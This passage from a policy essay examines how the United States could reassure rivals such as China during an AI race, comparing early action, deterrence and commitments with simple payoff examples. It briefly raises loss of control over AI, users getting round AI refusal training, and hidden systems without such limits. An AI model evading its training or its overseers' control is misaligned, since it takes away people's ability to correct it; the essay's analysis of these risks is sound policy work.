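He suggests requiring developers to deposit a smaller sum, which they would forfeit if they deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. That could work for a company under a government's authority, but a great power would have to join voluntarily, and it might accept losing the deposit if it valued winning enough.

The case for acting early is therefore stronger when the danger is loss of control than when it is a rival's deliberate use of AI. But early action helps only if it makes the system the developer eventually deploys safer, and a developer under attack might neglect safety.

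### How a leader could reassure its rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. The aim is to remove those countries' reason for attacking American AI projects early. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give any state a decisive strategic advantage, but fear of one could still start a war.

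Reassurance has to overcome a severe form of Fearon's commitment problem. A penalty that looks large today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and more powerful. A president who sincerely promised restraint might also have a successor who did not feel bound by that promise.

Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help much, because an aggressive state would pay the same amount to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. A public promise works better if breaking it would harm the state that made it, but the harm has to exceed the gain. If the leading state valued domination at 1,000 and would lose 200 from a ruined reputation, it would still gain 800 by breaking the promise. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign enemy, and a dominant country would need other governments' goodwill less.

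Patell and Guest suggest several steps the United States could take with existing institutions. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording of that requirement would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as one that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by machines might meet neither condition.

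They also describe more ambitious commitments, and where each could fail:

| Commitment | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held abroad | The United States uses its AI chips remotely, and the host country seizes or destroys them if it attacks | A dominant United States might take them back by force |
| Weapons that only retaliate | Built-in limits stop the weapons firing until an enemy attacks | Either side might deceive the sensors, or build other weapons without the limits |
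| Automatic penalties | A system cuts power to military data centres if it detects an American first strike | A false alarm could disable the defences of a country that had done nothing |
| AI that refuses to help | Developers train their systems not to help attack a country's sovereignty | Users might get round the training, or a secret system might lack it |

The last commitment is especially hard to verify. China would have to confirm that the known systems had these limits and that no secret system lacked them, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States. The limits would also have to carry over whenever an AI helped design its successor. Making them that permanent could prevent people from correcting a faulty system, so a measure meant to reassure China could increase the risk that everyone loses control of AI.

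Rivals are easier to reassure if they are unsure whether a developer will gain the power to dominate them. Suppose that China would lose 1,000 if the United States dominated it, and 200 if it fought a preventive war. If China were certain that the United States would gain the power to dominate it, it would prefer war unless it thought the chance of the United States using that power was below 20 per cent. If China instead thought there was only a one-in-four chance of the United States gaining the power, it would prefer peace as long as it thought the chance of the United States then using it was below 80 per cent. Modest commitments could be enough to convince China of that, and they would need to last only until China caught up.

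Sharing the benefits of AI is another way to reassure a rival, but Tan's model suggests that a small share would do little. With an even chance of alignment, promising the loser a tenth of the prize raises the value at which a state prefers to deploy from 20 to only 25. To remove the pressure to deploy too early, the loser would need about 49.5 per cent of the prize. But the model treats the prize as money that two sides can divide, and a rival might care more about its security than about an equal share.

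### How the three approaches compare

The United States or China could use all three approaches, but each makes different demands:

| | Early action | Deterrence after the threshold | Reassurance by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | From lost sales to a major war | Forces that can survive an attack, and a lasting risk of war | Little for promises; lost military freedom for stronger commitments |
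| Reliability | Best against a developer that depends on others or has one exposed site | Good against open attacks on nuclear states; poor against hidden attacks and accidents | Weak if rivals feel certain of domination, better if they have doubts |
| Reversibility | A state can lift sanctions but cannot undo a bombing | A state can change its threats, but the rival keeps its capability | Easy to reverse promises, which makes them less convincing |
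| Information needed | How close the rival is and which sites matter, before it crosses | Who attacked, after the event | Evidence for rivals that no secret system exists |

Deterrence requires far less information than the other two approaches. A government doesn't have to know how close a rival's project is to the threshold, as long as its own forces can survive whatever the rival builds. The other approaches depend on inspecting or spying on AI projects, which governments cannot yet do well. Better inspection would help, but it could also reveal to a state that it was about to lose, and Tan warns that such a state might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own.

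The approaches can also undermine one another. Mueller points out that a country cannot make its AI sites as safe as possible from attack and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. Sabotaging a rival's project would make later promises of restraint harder to believe. Some measures avoid this conflict, such as getting better at identifying who carried out a cyberattack, or making nuclear forces harder to destroy. They would strengthen deterrence without requiring anyone to attack first.

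Only the leader can offer a frightened state reassurance. If the leader refuses, the state must decide whether to act early or rely on deterrence.
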